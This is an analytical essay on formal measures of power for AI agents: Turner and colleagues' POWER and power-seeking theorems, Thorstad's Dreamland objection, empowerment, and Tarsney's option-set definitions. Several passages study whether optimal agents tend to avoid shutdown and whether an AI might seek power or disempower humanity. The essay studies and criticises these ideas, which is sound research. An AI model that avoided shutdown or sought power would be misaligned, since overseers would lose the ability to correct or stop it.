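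Suppose the robot is equally likely to have a second goal, which gives the hall 0.4, office A 0.1 and office B 0.5. Under that goal it should enter office B, and the optimal value is 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9. The average optimal value over the two goals is 1.0. A robot that had to choose a door before it had a goal would average only 0.8 with office A and 0.75 with office B. The average optimal value is higher because it assumes the robot can choose the door that best suits its goal.

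POWER adjusts this average in two ways:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

The first adjustment subtracts the reward of the present state, because the agent gets that reward whatever it does next. In the example, this leaves the average of 0.9 and 0.5, which is 0.7.

The factor (1 − γ)/γ keeps the measure from growing merely because the agent is patient. The weights on future steps add up to γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1 − γ), which is 1 if γ is 1/2, 9 if γ is 0.9 and 99 if γ is 0.99. An agent stuck in a room worth 1/2 per step would therefore collect a weighted total of 0.5, 4.5 or 49.5, although its situation is the same in each case. Dividing by the sum of the weights gives 1/2 every time. POWER is an average reward per future step, with nearer steps counting for more, averaged again over the possible goals.

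### Three states compared

Turner and colleagues compare three states, assuming that each state's reward is an independent random number, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. In the building, the terminal state is a cellar that the robot can never leave, which could represent being shut down. The left state is a west hall with doors to two offices, but the robot must return to the hall after one step in either office. The right state is an east hall with doors to two other offices, and the robot can stay in either one.

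In the cellar, the robot gets the same random reward at every step. The average of one such number is 1/2, so the cellar has a POWER of 1/2.

From the east hall, the robot can go to the better of two offices and stay there, so POWER is the expected maximum of two random numbers. The chance that both are below *x* is *x*², so the maximum has density 2*x* and its average is

∫₀¹ x · 2x dx = 2/3

The expected maximum of *n* such numbers is *n*/(*n* + 1), so a third office would raise the POWER of the east hall to 3/4.

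From the west hall, the robot can also choose the better office, but it spends only every other step there. With γ at 1/2, the odd steps have a total weight of 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/32 + … = 2/3. The even steps, which it spends back in the hall, have a total weight of 1/3. The hall's own reward averages 1/2, so the POWER of the west hall is 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 11/18, or about 0.61.

Counting the offices within reach would give the two halls the same score. Turner and colleagues reject measures based on which states an agent can reach, because such measures don't distinguish visiting a good state from being able to stay in it.

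The ranking can also depend on the discount rate, γ. In another of their examples, one state offers an immediate choice between two final states, and another offers a choice among three after a wait of one step. The first has a POWER of 2/3. The second has a POWER of (1 − γ) × 1/2 + γ × 3/4, which is 0.625 if γ is 1/2 and 0.725 if γ is 0.9. The second state therefore has more POWER only if the agent is patient enough that γ is above 2/3.

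### What is true by definition

The claim that being in a state with more POWER is useful to an agent on average is true by definition if "on average" refers to the same goals and discount rate used to define POWER. This is because POWER is the average future reward available to an agent that acts perfectly. The claim would hold even in a building where every door was locked, though no room would then have more POWER than any other.

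One of the paper's reasons for using average optimal value shows how such a measure could still be useful. If an agent repeatedly gets a new task from a known distribution, and has enough time between tasks to go anywhere, it should wait in the state with the highest average optimal value. An ambulance crew does something similar when it parks where it can, on average, reach the next patient soonest. This rule is good advice, but to follow it the crew also needs a map and some idea of where the calls will come from.

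By contrast, the claim that the east hall has more POWER than the cellar follows from the layout of the building and the assumption about rewards, and it would be false if someone locked the offices. The definition also does not imply that most agents will choose the state with more POWER, because a few goals that are much better served by one state can raise its average. Turner and colleagues reject the suspicion that optimal policies seek POWER "tautologically", and prove separate theorems about when most reward functions favour seeking it.

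### Which goals go into the average

The ranking reverses in the same building if the robot's only possible goal is to be shut down, so that the cellar has a reward of 1 and every other room has 0. The cellar then has a POWER of 1, the highest possible, and both halls have a POWER of 0 because neither leads to the cellar.

Such a goal can change the ranking even when it is unlikely. Let *p* be the probability that the robot wants only to be shut down, and suppose that its rewards are otherwise random, as before. The cellar's POWER is then *p* + (1 − *p*)/2, and the east hall's is 2(1 − *p*)/3. The cellar has more POWER than the east hall when *p* is greater than 1/7.

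In a discussion after a talk that Alexander Turner published as TurnTrout, a participant called habryka pointed out that averaging over goals requires deciding how much weight each goal gets, and that power might "appear" only under a very specific weighting. Turner answered that, in a system with finitely many states, one can use the distribution that assumes least about the rewards, or at least make the rewards independent and identically distributed. He thinks this recovers the normal notion of power. He was less sure what to use for utility functions in general, since there are infinitely many of them.

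There is a good case for using neutral distributions to represent ignorance. Tarsney requires that swapping the utilities of any two outcomes leave the probability of a goal unchanged, because an observer who knows nothing about an agent's goals has no reason to favour one outcome over another. A distribution containing only the goal of being shut down fails this test. But an observer's ignorance is not evidence about which goals agents have, and people usually build AI systems for particular purposes.

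Turner and colleagues concede that they could not prove much of interest without assuming independent, identically distributed rewards, because a tailored distribution could favour any action. They suspect that realistic goals also favour power, and give the examples of cleaning a room, making coffee and creating a vaccine, none of which a deactivated agent can do. This argument is reasonable, but it relies on examining what would serve particular goals.

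Which state has more POWER can also depend on which neutral distribution is used. Suppose each state's reward is the higher of two random numbers instead of a single one. This still treats all states alike, but in the example with the wait, the discount rate at which the two options are equal rises from 2/3 to 0.7. For an agent with γ = 0.68, switching from the first distribution to the second therefore changes which state gives it more POWER.

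POWER also depends on how the modeller divides the world into states. If the two east offices differ only in their wallpaper, one modeller may count them as two states and another as one. In the second model, the robot has no choice to make in the east hall, so the hall's POWER is 1/2 instead of 2/3.

### Recognising POWER without knowing the goals

An observer can calculate a state's POWER without knowing what a particular agent wants, but must work out how useful the state is for each goal in the distribution. POWER is therefore not a fully independent characterisation of power, and the observer can't present the state's usefulness for those goals as a further discovery.

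With a neutral distribution over goals, however, POWER can sometimes be compared without calculating it. If a robot can stay in any of three offices from one hall and in only two from another, the floor plan shows which hall has more POWER. The number of offices is defined independently of POWER, so it is a small theorem that more offices mean more POWER. Tarsney goes further and leaves goal distributions out of his definitions of power, which compare the sets of outcomes an agent can bring about.

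The shortcut is harder to apply to money or computers, because nobody has a complete model of the world. Turner and colleagues accept that people rarely specify the model for a real task. They suggest arguing instead that any reasonable model would have the relevant feature, for instance that shutdown is one state among a great many. This seems plausible for shutdown, but most possessions don't correspond to a single state, and their effect on an agent's options depends on many other things.

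POWER is also a poor guide to what an agent currently owns when the discount rate γ is close to 1. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can move with certainty between two states in one step in either direction, the POWER of the two states differs by less than (1 − γ)/γ, which is about 0.01 when γ is 0.99. A patient agent that can always pick up a tool therefore has almost as much POWER before picking it up as after, since the measure already includes what the agent could do with the tool later. In the discussion after his talk, TurnTrout called this "the big issue" with thinking about power in terms of optimal value. If an agent has consistent beliefs and already knows how to get out of a box, it has no reason to expect that getting out will make it more powerful.

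### Power as a disposition

Turner and colleagues justify the definition philosophically by describing power as the ability to achieve goals in general. They associate this idea with the dispositional school of thought, citing Faridun Sattarov's *Power and Technology* (2019). On this view, someone can have power without using it. A rich man who spends nothing is still powerful because of what he could buy.

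This is a good reason to measure what an agent could do instead of what it does, but it doesn't require averaging over goals. The political scientist Keith Dowding, quoted in *power and luck* (2012), also treats power as a disposition, but he defines "outcome power" as the ability to bring about outcomes or help bring them about. In *The Grammar of Social Power* (2021), Abizadeh likewise argues that an agent's social power is a relation between the agent and outcomes.

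Elsewhere, Dowding defines power by an actor's probability of getting what he wants across possible worlds that differ only in what other people prefer. POWER instead varies the agent's own goals and holds everyone else's behaviour fixed. Someone who succeeds only because the people around him happen to be obliging could therefore have a lot of POWER, although Dowding would attribute much of his success to luck.

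Defining power by optimal value also conflicts with the ordinary idea of ability. Some policy has you choosing next week's winning lottery numbers, but Turner and colleagues agree that it seems wrong to say you have the power to win. TurnTrout gives a more extreme example, in which a dozen soldiers are about to shoot you. Your average optimal value is probably still high, because some strange sequence of movements might incapacitate anyone who saw it, and an optimal policy would begin with it.

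To handle such cases, Turner and colleagues replace the best possible policy with the best one the agent knows about. They imagine an agent that can go left to a choice between two final states, or right to a choice among three. On the right, the agent has an astronomical number of actions, and all but two lead to the same final state. Each of those two leads to a different one of the remaining states. With uniform rewards and γ close to 1, the right has more POWER than the left, 3/4 against 2/3. But an agent that has not found the two rare actions can expect only 1/2 on the right, so in practice it has more power on the left.

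The revised measure is closer to the ordinary meaning of "power", but it requires the observer to know which policies an agent can find. Ben Pace, another participant in the discussion, asked how anyone could work that out. TurnTrout suggested limiting the agent's data or the time it spends searching, but said he had no clean answer yet.

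## Whether most goals favour the more powerful option

POWER is an average over goals, so a few large values can make it high even if another option is better for most goals. Suppose an agent is equally likely to have any of three goals. Under these goals, option A gives optimal values of 10, 1 and 1, and option B gives 2, 2 and 2. Option A has the higher average (4 against 2), but an agent with the second or third goal does better with B. Predicting that the agent will take the option with the higher average will therefore be wrong two times in three.

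So "most goals favour more power" can be false even if "power" means average optimal value. Turner and colleagues write that POWER depends on the mean optimal value, whereas the probability that an option is best behaves more like a median. In the example, A's median value is 1 and B's is 2.

The average also depends on the scale of each reward function. Dividing all of the first goal's rewards by 10 doesn't change what an agent with that goal should do. But the values for A are now 1, 1 and 1, and those for B are 0.2, 2 and 2, so B has the higher average (1.4 against 1). The number of goals favouring each option stays the same, at one for A and two for B.

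### When the more powerful option is out of the way

Turner and colleagues prove that the same thing can happen in a Markov decision process. The following layout produces the same figures as their example. A robot in a lobby can go to a workshop or to a hall. From the workshop, it can go on to the hall or stay where it is permanently. From the hall, it must enter one of two offices and stay there. Each room's reward is again an independent random number between 0 and 1, and the robot discounts future reward very little (γ is close to 1).

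From the workshop, the robot can end up in any of three rooms, so the workshop has a POWER of 3/4. From the hall it can end up in only two, so the hall has a POWER of 2/3. But the three rooms are equally likely to have the highest reward. With probability 1/3 the best room is the workshop, and the robot should go there. With probability 2/3 the best room is one of the offices, and the robot should go straight to the hall, because visiting the workshop first would only delay its arrival.

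In this example, most goals favour the option with less POWER, even though POWER is defined as before. So the claim that most goals favour more POWER is not true by definition. In his thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner captions the example "Power-seeking is not necessarily convergently instrumental".

Turner gives a similar example in the post *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*. A student can go to college and then choose between two careers, or go to trade school, which offers a third career and still lets them attend college afterwards. Trade school gives the student more power. But if every way of rewarding the careers is equally likely, going straight to college is the best plan two-thirds of the time.

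He concedes that states with high power are sometimes "just too out-of-the-way". He writes that the example rules out a theorem that agents seek whichever future states have the most resources or power. An observer therefore can't predict that agents will pursue a state from knowing only that it has more resources, and must also know where the agent starts.

In the same post, Turner admits that one of his earlier results was "a bit tautological". It divided a state's POWER among the courses of action open to the agent. Each course contributes the probability that it is the best one, multiplied by the average reward when it is. If one set of courses contributes 2K times as much POWER as another, the result implies that it is at least K times as likely to contain the best one. In the workshop example, the offices contribute 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2 to the workshop's POWER, and staying in the workshop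 contributes 1/3 × 3/4 = 1/4. The offices contribute twice as much, so K is 1, and an office is at least as likely as the workshop to be the best room. But calculating these contributions requires already knowing the probabilities 2/3 and 1/3, so the result adds no information about them.

### Counting permutations

The theorems in the published paper avoid this circularity because they start from the layout of the environment. They rely on permutations of a reward function, which keep the same rewards but rearrange them among the states.

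Suppose a lobby has two doors. The left door leads through a west passage to a cellar, which again represents shutdown. The right door leads through an east passage to two offices, A and B. The robot can't turn back, and it stays permanently in the cellar or whichever office it enters. Its goal gives a reward of 1 in one room and 0 everywhere else.

This goal has six permutations, one for each room that could hold the reward. The robot should go left if that room is the west passage or the cellar, and right if it is the east passage, office A or office B. If it is the lobby, the two doors are equally good. Three permutations therefore favour going right and two favour going left.

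Turner and colleagues say that an inequality holds for "most" reward functions if, among the permutations of any reward function, at least as many satisfy it as satisfy its reverse. They compare this to a vote. A tie is enough, so "most" is weaker here than in ordinary use. They count permutations of a goal distribution in the same way.

Going left can't win the vote because the right side of the building contains a copy of the left side. If we swap the names "west passage" and "east passage", and "cellar" and "office A", every route on the left becomes a route on the right. The relabelling may only swap states in pairs or leave them alone, so doing it twice restores the original names. It must also preserve timing, because the theory represents each option as a record of how often the agent visits each state, with later visits counting for less.

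Applying the same swap to the rewards turns any reward function that favours going left into one that favours going right. For instance, a reward in the cellar moves to office A, and a reward in the west passage moves to the east passage. The swap never turns two different reward functions into the same one, so at least as many must favour right as favour left. In the example, more favour right, because a reward in office B also favours going right and office B has no counterpart on the left.

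### What the theorems prove

Proposition 6.6 compares the POWER of two states. It applies when the courses of action available from the first state include a copy of those available from the second, apart from any that could never be the single best choice under any reward function. The first state then has at least as much POWER as the second at every discount rate, under most permutations of any goal distribution with bounded rewards. In the building, the east passage therefore tends to have more POWER than the west passage.

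The proposition is compatible with the earlier observation that the cellar has the highest possible POWER if the robot can only want to be shut down. Permuting that distribution produces others in which the robot can only want to be in office A, in the lobby, and so on. Each of these distributions counts equally in the proposition.

Proposition 6.9 is about choosing between two actions. Here the courses of action that begin with the first action must contain a copy of those that begin with the second. The proposition has two parts, each with a further condition:

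- If the agent can't return to its present state after taking the second action, the first action leads to at least as much POWER under most permutations.
- If the agent can reach the states beyond the two actions only by taking one of those actions now, or another with the same effects, the first action is optimal under at least as many permutations as the second.

Both parts hold at every discount rate, and the building with the cellar meets all the conditions. If an observer's goal distribution makes every state's reward independent and identically distributed, permuting it changes nothing. Going right is then at least as likely to be optimal as going left under that distribution itself, not just under most of its permutations.

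The workshop example does not meet the condition about copies. Going through the workshop gets the robot to an office one step later than going straight to the hall, so no relabelling can turn the direct route into one that begins with the workshop.

Such delays don't matter in Theorem 6.13, which applies to agents that care only about their average reward over an unlimited future. That average depends on the share of time they spend in each state in the long run. Suppose one set of these long-run patterns contains a copy of another set, and neither set shares any states with the remaining patterns that could be uniquely best. Then, under most permutations, the first set is at least as likely as the second to contain a best pattern.

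This theorem concerns where agents end up, and it does not always determine which way they go first. In the workshop example, the robot can reach three final rooms through the workshop and two of those three through the hall. The theorem implies that the robot's best final room is at least as likely to be one of the three as one of the two, which is obvious because the two are among the three. This gives the robot no reason to visit the workshop.

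Turner and colleagues can predict the agent's action only at a state where two actions lead to separate sets of long-run patterns and one set contains a copy of the other. The action that leads to the larger set then tends to be both optimal and POWER-seeking.

Shutdown is the main example, because an agent that enters a terminal state can't go on to anything else. It follows as a corollary that agents tend not to stay permanently in any one state if they could stay in others. A robot may still pause in the middle of a room and leave later, so the corollary does not imply that it will avoid that spot. But the robot can't leave the shutdown state, so it tends to avoid entering it. In the video game Pac-Man, a player who survives the next move can still reach thousands of long-run outcomes, so most reward functions favour surviving it, including many that are nothing like the game's usual score.

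### Which environments meet the conditions

None of these conditions depends on the goals an agent actually has, so an inspector with a complete floor plan could check them without knowing the robot's goals. The results are therefore theorems of the same kind as the birthday theorem, and using them to predict behaviour requires checking whether a real environment has the right layout.

Turner and colleagues say the symmetries that Propositions 6.6 and 6.9 require are hard to satisfy. They think Theorem 6.13 applies more widely, because many environments have a regular structure, such as several similar rooms. They also find it reasonable to expect forks wherever actions are irreversible. This is plausible, since people often face choices they can't undo, but it is a judgement about the world that they don't support with a survey of real environments.

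They acknowledge that chance can also stop the theorem from applying. Suppose the doors from the east passage are unreliable, so that a robot which tries to enter one office ends up in the other one time in ten. The robot still has a choice between two offices, but no relabelling can turn certain arrival in the cellar into a nine-in-ten chance of arriving in office A, so the right side no longer contains a copy of the left.

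The conclusion can then fail as well. Suppose the robot's goal gives a reward of 0 in one bad room and 1 in every other room. There are again six permutations:

- If the bad room is the cellar, the robot should go right.
- If it is office A or office B, the robot should go left, because going right carries at least a one-in-ten risk of being stuck in the bad room.
- If it is the lobby or a passage, the choice makes no difference to the average reward in the long run.

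Two permutations now favour the cellar and only one favours the offices, but this doesn't show that random goals usually favour shutdown. If each room's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, going right is still best for about 63 per cent of goals. That figure comes from a calculation for this particular distribution of goals, not from the theorem, which no longer guarantees the result for every reward function.

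The theorems also assume that an agent always knows which state it is in and acts optimally. Turner and colleagues say that neither is usually true in practice. They expect their main conclusions to generalise, but they do not claim to have proved that a superintelligent AI would seek power.

### Dreamland

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) objects to the counting by replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a network of states that an agent can never leave. Inside it, the agent can move from any state to any other, but it only does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere. By Proposition 6.9, most permutations then favour entering it.

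Suppose the building's cellar is replaced with six connected dream rooms. The robot's goal still rewards a single room, which could now be any of eleven. Seven permutations of the goal favour going left (the west passage and the six dream rooms), three favour going right, and the one that rewards the lobby favours neither. Before the change, three favoured going right and two favoured going left.

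Thorstad thinks this presents Turner and colleagues with a dilemma. If they accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, the danger is easy to remove, because designers can tell AI agents about Dreamland. If they reply that a sophisticated agent would treat the dream states as much the same, they give up the kind of argument that led them to expect agents to avoid shutdown, because whether shutdown is one state or a thousand would make little difference to what such an agent did.

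Dreamland does not refute the theorem, because changing the layout changes which side contains a copy of the other. But it makes the result look less important, since a modeller can reverse the result by adding states that hardly anyone would care about.

One response to the first half of the dilemma is to doubt that a real Dreamland could be large enough. It would have to run on a computer, and an agent that stayed outside might be able to count the same sheep on its own computer and also do everything else the outside world allows. The outside world would then contain a copy of Dreamland instead of the reverse. But this response still counts every number of sheep as a separate outcome that an agent might value above all others, which is the implausible part of the example.

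It seems better to accept the second half, and Thorstad has considerable sympathy for it. Goals usually concern particular features of outcomes, such as whether a patient recovers or whether there is coffee in the pot. Dream states do not differ in these features, so an agent that wants to make coffee should treat all of Dreamland much like shutdown. It still has a reason to avoid both, because it can make coffee only outside them. But this reasoning depends on a premise about what agents want, and the theorems were appealing because they seemed to hold without one.

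### Permuted goals and actual agents

Even if everyone agrees on the list of states, we may learn little about a particular agent from facts about permuted goals. Thorstad illustrates this with an agent that can shut itself down or enter a left or right wing with two rooms each. It values shutdown at 3, each left room at 2, each right room at 1, and everything else at 0, so it shuts itself down. Swapping the value of shutdown with that of a room in either wing would give it a reason to enter that wing, but the agent acts on the values it has. If it is uncertain about its rewards, its probabilities already account for that uncertainty, and the permutations give it nothing further to consider.

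Thorstad thinks the claim must therefore be about agents that designers might easily have produced instead. On this reading, an agent that accepts shutdown does so by luck, because slightly different training could have given it one of the many permuted goals that favour avoiding shutdown.

He doubts that an agent could so easily have had the permuted goals. Suppose he can help an old lady cross the street or rob her, and values these outcomes at 1 and −100. Swapping the values would make him a robber, but he doesn't think he could easily have had the swapped values. Adding the options of blackmail, at −150, and murder, at −500, gives 24 permutations, 18 of which rank a crime highest. The share of permutations that favour crime has risen from a half to three quarters, but he is hardly any more likely to commit a crime.

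The objection is convincing against anyone who treats the count as a probability. Turner and colleagues partly anticipate it. They note that "most" gives every permutation equal weight, although people may be more likely to specify some reward functions than others. They also acknowledge that AI designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but reply that designers may still find it hard to choose a permutation that does not encourage harmful power-seeking.

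On this view, the count matters mainly when designers fail. Suppose they want a robot that will go to the cellar, and they succeed 95 per cent of the time. When they fail, the robot gets a random goal, and the cellar is the best of the three final rooms for one in three of these goals. About 3.3 per cent of all robots (5 per cent × 2/3) will then avoid the cellar. That is a small minority, but the failures don't cancel out, because twice as many of the robots with random goals avoid the cellar as go to it.

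The calculation assumes that a failed design is like a random permutation, which Thorstad would probably reject. He argues that a superintelligent agent would need far less than perfect moral learning or training data to conclude that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity. If he is right, an agent that missed its designers' target would usually miss it only slightly. Settling this would require studying the goals that training actually produces, since the theorems do not model training.

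Turner and Tadepalli try to narrow this gap in a later paper, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, which drops the assumption that agents act optimally. They consider decision-makers that someone can redirect towards different outcomes by changing a parameter, such as the reward function used in training. They speculate that different reward settings would train different internal goals into an agent, much as altering a person's reward circuitry would change that person's priorities. If so, training could produce many of the permuted goals. Thorstad answers that this conjecture goes well beyond what they have proved. The conjecture also leaves open how often each goal would result, because designers do not choose reward settings at random.

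Turner has since become more critical of the original approach. In May 2023 he added a note to his post *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, an informal account of the theorems. He called the post "beautiful, correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment", and said it gives a very unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in reinforcement learning. He referred readers to another of his essays, *Reward is not the optimization target*.

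## Power as a larger set of options

Changing the goals included in the average can reverse which of two states has more POWER. Some researchers avoid this by defining power as what an agent can bring about, regardless of its goals. Because this definition does not mention goals, researchers who use it still have to show that power is useful for achieving them.

### Empowerment

Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, begin by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew. Most people would say yes, even if they have no bottle to open. Salge and his co-authors suggest that people value being prepared, and they measure this with a quantity called empowerment, which Klyubin and colleagues introduced in 2005. It measures how much an agent's actions can affect what the agent later senses:

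empowerment = max [H(S) − H(S | A)]

Here *A* is an action or sequence of actions, and *S* is the later state of the agent's sensors. H(S) is an observer's uncertainty about that state, in bits, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the observer knows which action the agent took. Their difference is the information the action gives about the state. The maximum is over all ways of choosing actions at random, because empowerment depends on what the agent could do, not on what it does.

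If every action has exactly one result, H(S | A) is zero, and empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach. For example, Salge and colleagues describe an agent on a grid that can stay where it is or move one square north, east, south or west. In the open it can reach 5 squares in one step, which gives log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. In a corner it can reach only 3, which gives 1.58 bits. In two steps it can reach 13 squares from the open (3.70 bits) and 6 from the corner (2.58 bits).

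Unreliable actions lower an agent's empowerment. An agent with two buttons that light two different lamps has 1 bit of empowerment. If each button lights the wrong lamp one time in ten, the agent has about 0.53 bits.

An observer can work all this out from a map of the grid, without knowing what the agent wants. The claim that empowerment is useful is therefore not true by definition. Salge and colleagues hypothesise that seeking empowerment helps with a range of goals, but they accept an exception. An agent that maximises empowerment will not seek out a goal state where empowerment is low, such as the corner of the grid.

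### Nine bits of nothing useful

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves that an agent can have high empowerment and still be unable to achieve any goal it might have. In the paper's example, a person has three steps to act and may have any one of four goals. A robot decides which of two sets of controls will work.

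One set consists of seven switches that have nothing to do with her goals. At each of three steps she can flip one switch or leave them all alone, so there are 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, and her empowerment is log₂ 512 = 9 bits. The other set lets her achieve any one of the four goals at any of the three steps, or none, which makes 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 histories, or 3.70 bits. A robot that tried to maximise her empowerment would therefore give her the switches.

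The two quantities also differ in settings less artificial than this example. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each, in which every outcome was a possible goal and there were no useless switches. They ranked the states by empowerment and by a score that rises as the goals become more attainable. The average rank correlation was 0.58, so the two rankings put about 79 per cent of pairs of states in the same order. Empowerment was therefore a fair guide to usefulness in these environments, but only because of how they were built.

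One could also exclude the useless switches from the calculation. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) does this with a "sensor" that selects the parts of the future state that an agent seeks to control. But choosing the right sensor requires knowing something about what the agent wants.

Turner and colleagues object to how empowerment handles time. Its value can depend heavily on how many steps one chooses to look ahead. From the west hall described earlier, the robot can enter either of two offices but must return after one step. After an odd number of steps it could be in either office, which gives 1 bit, but after an even number it can only be in the hall, which gives 0 bits. Empowerment keeps alternating between these values however far ahead one looks, whereas the hall's POWER approaches 7/12 as the discount rate approaches 1.

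They also show that an agent can have the same empowerment in two situations but more control in one of them. Suppose a robot goes through one of two corridors and then stays in one of two rooms. In one building, each corridor leads to a different room. In another, each corridor leads to both rooms. In both buildings, the robot can be in either of two places after any number of steps, so it has 1 bit of empowerment. But it can choose its corridor and room independently only in the second building, which matters if it has preferences about both.

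Turner and colleagues acknowledge that one could adjust empowerment to handle these cases, perhaps by counting whole histories instead of final states. The robot would then have 1 bit in the first building and 2 bits in the second. That change would not help with the useless switches, because the figure of 9 bits is already based on whole histories.

### Lotteries and random goals

Tarsney also leaves goals out of his definitions of power, but then asks how agents with unknown goals would choose between more and less of it. Suppose a councillor can influence whether an empty plot becomes a park, a library or a car park, and she must choose between seats on two committees. Tarsney represents a choice like this as a decision tree, which branches wherever the agent chooses or a chance event occurs, and ends in final outcomes.

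A strategy specifies what the councillor would do at every point where she has a choice. Each strategy gives her a lottery, which is a probability for each outcome. One lottery might be 1/2 for a park, 1/4 for a library and 1/4 for a car park, or (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) for short. A seat's option set is all the lotteries she could get from it. She can also pick a strategy at random, so any mixture of two lotteries in the set is in the set too.

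An observer who knows nothing about her goals can treat her utility function as randomly generated. For Tarsney, this means drawing it from a probability distribution that meets three conditions:

- **Symmetric:** swapping the utilities of different outcomes does not change how likely a utility function is.
- **Regular:** no range of possible utilities has zero probability.
- **Almost surely non-uniform:** the probability that she values all outcomes equally is zero, because an agent like that has no goals.

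He assumes nothing else about the distribution, not even that the utilities of different outcomes are independent.

A ranking of option sets is weakly convergent if a random agent is always at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked of two options as the lower-ranked one. It is strictly convergent if she is always more likely to choose the higher-ranked one, and absolutely convergent if she chooses it with probability 1. These claims must hold for every distribution that meets the three conditions. If both options have the same expected utility, she chooses between them at random.

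### Four ways to compare option sets

Tarsney offers four definitions of having more power, and proves how strongly each one converges:

| Definition | An option gives more power than another if its option set… | Strongest grade |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | contains every lottery in the other set, and more | strict |
| Interiority | contains every lottery in the other set, with room to spare on all sides | absolute |
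| Permuted inclusion | meets the condition for inclusion after one relabels the outcomes | weak |
| Permuted interiority | meets the condition for interiority after one relabels the outcomes | strict |

Suppose one seat lets the councillor guarantee a park or a library, and another lets her guarantee a park, a library or a car park. The second seat includes all the options of the first, so she can do at least as well with it. She does strictly better only if she likes the car park best, which has a probability of 1/3 if no two uses ever tie. Otherwise, both seats are equally good and she picks at random, so she takes the seat with more options with probability 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3.

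Proving that inclusion is strictly convergent in general requires showing that some agents will always want the extra lotteries. Each lottery can be drawn as a point in a triangle, with a corner for each use of the plot. Because the councillor can mix strategies, an option set has no holes or dents, so a straight line can separate any lottery outside the smaller set from the whole of that set. Some utility function increases across the line and ranks the lottery above everything in the smaller set. Slightly different utility functions do the same, and regularity gives them a positive probability.

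To illustrate interiority, suppose one seat leaves the plot to an equal draw, whatever the councillor does. Another lets her raise the chance of any one use to 1/2, with 1/4 for each of the others. She prefers the second seat unless she values all three uses equally. Tarsney's proof takes the best lottery in the smaller set and shifts a little probability from an outcome she likes less to one she likes more. The new lottery has a higher expected utility, and it is still in the larger set because the smaller set lies in the larger set's interior.

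Neither definition can compare a seat that guarantees a park or a library with one that guarantees a library or a car park, although the councillor seems equally powerful in both. The permuted definitions solve this by ignoring which outcome is which, but permuted inclusion is no longer strictly convergent. Suppose one seat gives the park, library and car park chances of (1/2, 1/3, 1/6), and another offers a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping the park and the library turns the first seat's lottery into (1/3, 1/2, 1/6), which the second seat also offers, so the second seat gives more power. The car park has the same chance in all three lotteries, so the councillor takes the first seat if she prefers the park to the library and the second if she prefers the library. By symmetry, these preferences are equally likely, so she is no more likely to take the seat that gives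 more power.

Permuted interiority makes a random agent more likely, but not certain, to choose the more powerful option. Suppose one seat fixes the lottery at (3/5, 1/5, 1/5), and a second, more powerful seat offers every lottery in which the library has a chance of at least 1/2. A councillor who cares only about the park will take the first seat, which gives the park a chance of 3/5, because the second gives it at most 1/2. If the three utilities are drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1, the second seat is better with probability 25/36 (about 69 per cent).

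### Tarsney's answer to the charge of triviality

Tarsney admits that his results about inclusion and interiority "might seem too trivial to be interesting", and he quotes Gallow's argument that a cost-free ability to pursue one's ends is useful by definition. He replies that his results are not tautologies, except perhaps in the sense that all mathematical truths are, but agrees they are fairly elementary.

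He gives two reasons why elementary results may still matter. One is that they imply something about drawbacks and risks. Suppose the councillor gives the park a utility of 1, the library 1/2 and the car park 0. The equal draw is then worth 1/2 to her, and the seat that lets her raise one option's chance to 1/2 is worth 1/2 + 1/8 = 5/8. If campaigning for the better seat brings a probability *p* of a scandal that ends in a car park, she should campaign if (1 − *p*) × 5/8 is more than 1/2, that is, if *p* is below 20 per cent. If she liked the library as much as the park, the limit would be about 11 per cent.

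Any agent with a non-uniform utility function would run some risk to gain power in the sense of interiority. With inclusion, an agent may run a risk, but only if it wants one of the extra lotteries. These claims about behaviour go beyond saying that power is useful. But they guarantee only that an agent will accept a small enough risk, and the arguments about catastrophe concern a very large harm. According to Thorstad, an agent might accept the disempowerment of humanity because it cares far too little about disempowerment, or because it values some other goal so strongly that feasible progress towards it would outweigh the harm. Tarsney's theorems don't imply that either is likely.

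Tarsney also sets aside agents that object to seeking power as such. If an agent could be arbitrarily averse to seeking power, no goal would be absolutely convergent. He suspects that the weaker grades of convergence would still hold, because an observer who knows nothing about an agent has no reason to think it more likely to be averse to power-seeking than attracted to it.

His other reason is that the results cover several of the instrumental goals on the older lists. A destroyed agent has only one lottery available. If it could have got the same lottery by staying alive and doing nothing, then survival gives it at least as much power as death, and usually more. This condition often seems close to true, but it can fail. For example, a hostage who does nothing is still worth a ransom to her captors, so her inactivity doesn't lead to the same outcomes as her death.

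Free information can't shrink an option set either, because an agent can always act as it would have without it. Gallow describes a case in which this reasoning fails. Researchers analyse the program of an agent that wants only paperclips, and their predictions are never wrong. If they predict that it will hand over one paperclip later, they give it 100 in advance. They will then tell the agent their prediction unless it gives them 90 paperclips.

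Once the agent knows the prediction, it has no reason to hand over a paperclip. The researchers will have predicted this, so the agent can expect to end up with nothing. If it does not know the prediction and follows evidential decision theory, which recommends the act the agent would be most glad to learn it had chosen, it will hand over the paperclip and can expect to have 100 − 90 − 1 = 9. So unless it can stick to a plan made in advance, it should give up 90 paperclips to avoid free information. The case does not contradict Tarsney's theorem, because chance events in his trees have fixed probabilities, whereas this prediction depends on how the agent will choose. But it shows that even the value of free information depends on an assumption about the agent's situation.

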